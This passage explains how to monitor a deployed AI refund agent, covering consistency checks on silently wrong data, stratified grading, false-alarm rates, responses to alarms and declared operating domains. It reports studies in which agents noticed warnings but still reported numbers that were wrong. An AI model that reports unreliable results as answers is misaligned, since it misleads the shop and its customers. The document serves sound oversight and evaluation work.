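Suppose the shop's database holds 1,200 returns from March, of which 90 were voucher purchases. The agent asks for the voucher returns but gets the filter's name slightly wrong, so the database ignores the filter and gives back all 1,200 records without an error. SilentGuard then queries the returns that were not voucher purchases, and the database ignores that filter too and gives back the same 1,200. The two counts add up to 2,400 instead of the unfiltered total of 1,200, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. With a working filter, the counts would be 90 and 1,110, which add up to 1,200 as the rule requires.

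The rule can't detect a mistake that changes both counts but not their sum. If the database wrongly treats 60 gift-card purchases as voucher purchases, the counts become 150 and 1,050, which still add up to 1,200.

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on counting tasks in which the database silently returned wrong numbers. The results depended heavily on what happened after the rule detected a problem.

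| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0–4% |

The agents often noticed the warning and stated lower confidence, but most still reported the number. SilentGuard therefore leaves the decision to the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls. If a query fails the check, the harness repeats it once. If it fails again, the harness withholds the number, and it accepts only counts that have passed. On three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, this cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

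SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. When a quarter of tasks contain a fault, agents with the guard answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without it, they answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers are wrong. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 64 right answers and 2 wrong ones with the guard, compared with 68 right and 22 wrong without it.

These figures apply to faults that the rule can detect. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues invented after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Silent faults occur in practice. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 mishandled at least one plausible mistake without reporting an error. When agents received slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, they gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time without the guard and 21.3% with it. Nearly all of that improvement came from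 a simpler check that compared the filter names with the API's published list.

SilentGuard protects an agent from bad data. It doesn't catch an agent that receives correct data and applies the wrong rule to it.

### Grading where the failures are

If no rule covers a mistake, somebody has to grade results, and the number needed depends heavily on which ones they choose. If the changed voucher rule raises the failure rate on unfamiliar requests from 21% to 41%, grading about 30 unfamiliar requests is enough to detect the increase, compared with about 1,400 requests chosen at random. The shop receives 30 unfamiliar requests in under an hour and a half.

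Stratified sampling divides cases into groups and samples each group separately. The groups don't have to be perfect. The program in the input-monitoring example flags 80% of unfamiliar requests and 5% of familiar ones. Fewer than half of the requests it flags are unfamiliar, but the failure rate among flagged requests still rises from about 10% to 19%, and about 80 graded outcomes are enough to detect that increase.

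The shop also has to keep grading familiar requests. If it shortens the return period without telling the agent, the failure rate on familiar requests might rise from 1% to 2%, which adds about as many failures as the change in the voucher rule. Grading only unfamiliar requests would never reveal this increase. Detecting it takes about 790 graded familiar requests, which is about half as many as random grading needs but far more than 30.

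Stratified grading only modestly improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. With 1,000 grades for the refund agent, the best split is about 820 familiar requests and 180 unfamiliar ones. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of traffic then gives an estimate as precise as grading about 1,500 requests chosen at random.

### Three false alarms for every real one

The refund agent fails 200 times a day and succeeds 9,800 times. Even a monitor that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags only 5% of the successes raises 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about a quarter of its 650 alarms are right. Checking them at five minutes each takes 54 hours of staff time a day. The rate of wrongly flagged successes matters most, because successes are so much more common than failures.

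| Successes wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 98 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 94% |

Test results can therefore be misleading about how well a monitor will work in deployment. On τ²-Bench, where a third of runs fail, PrefixGuard flagged 88% of failures and 11% of successes, so about four in five of its alarms were correct. With the same two rates on the refund agent's traffic, only about one in seven alarms would be correct.

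Even so, alarms that are right a quarter of the time make checking much more productive. A reviewer who checks 650 flagged requests finds 160 failures, compared with 13 in a random 650. The bigger danger may be the 40 failures the monitor misses, since they may cluster too. If most of them are voucher refunds, that group will go unnoticed every day, however many alarms the staff check.

### What should an alarm do?

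Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies and either halts the agent or brings in a person. It recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when actions are hard to undo, and when the agent has more freedom, such as choosing its own tools. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending messages, and a refund agent does both. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive its alerts.

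Which alarms a person should check depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a check costs the shop $3, and a mistaken refund loses the whole amount. If a flagged refund has a 25% chance of being wrong, the expected loss on the $6 mug is $1.50, which is less than the cost of the check. For the $9,000 watch, even the ordinary 1% failure rate means an expected loss of $90, so the shop should check that refund even without an alarm.

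Alarms that don't justify a person's time can trigger an automatic response instead. The agent can abstain, leaving the request undecided, or the harness can fall back on a safe action, such as holding the payment and telling the customer that it is under review. Either response works only if the alarm comes before the payment is sent.

Another response is to let the agent try again. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. Rerunning them from there without feedback fixed 16%, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. Across all 120 runs in that test, success rose from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so the repairs broke none. When a tool was broken, though, retrying returned the same bad result. In research tasks, Li and colleagues did better by restarting runs that ended with low confidence than by intervening partway.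 A monitor with many false alarms can do harm, because interrupting a run that would have succeeded may make it fail.

### A declared operating domain

Makers of driverless cars declare an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. Outside it, the car should stop safely or hand over control. Rabanser and colleagues find similar principles across safety-critical engineering, where systems should perform stably throughout their operating range, detect its limits, and defer to people beyond them.

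An operator can write such a domain for an agent. The refund agent's domain might cover orders under $500, returns within the stated period, and payment by card or bank transfer. A program checks each order record before the agent may pay, and orders outside the domain go to staff.

The new voucher is not on the list of permitted cases, so requests involving it go to staff even if nobody foresaw the problem. A similarity score could easily let the same requests through because the messages look ordinary. If the agent fails on all 100 voucher requests a day, sending them to staff cuts its daily failures from 200 to 100. A list of forbidden cases would do this only if somebody had thought to add the voucher.

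The domain can cover only features that the program can check. A change in the correct action, such as a shorter return period, does the same damage within the domain until someone updates the list. A narrow domain also sends familiar work to staff, who can fall behind when many unusual cases arrive at once, as happened in Waymo's blackout.

Official guidance on monitoring is still at an early stage. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), proposes categories of monitoring and lists gaps, barriers and open questions. The practitioners it quotes repeatedly ask for guidance on which methods to use.
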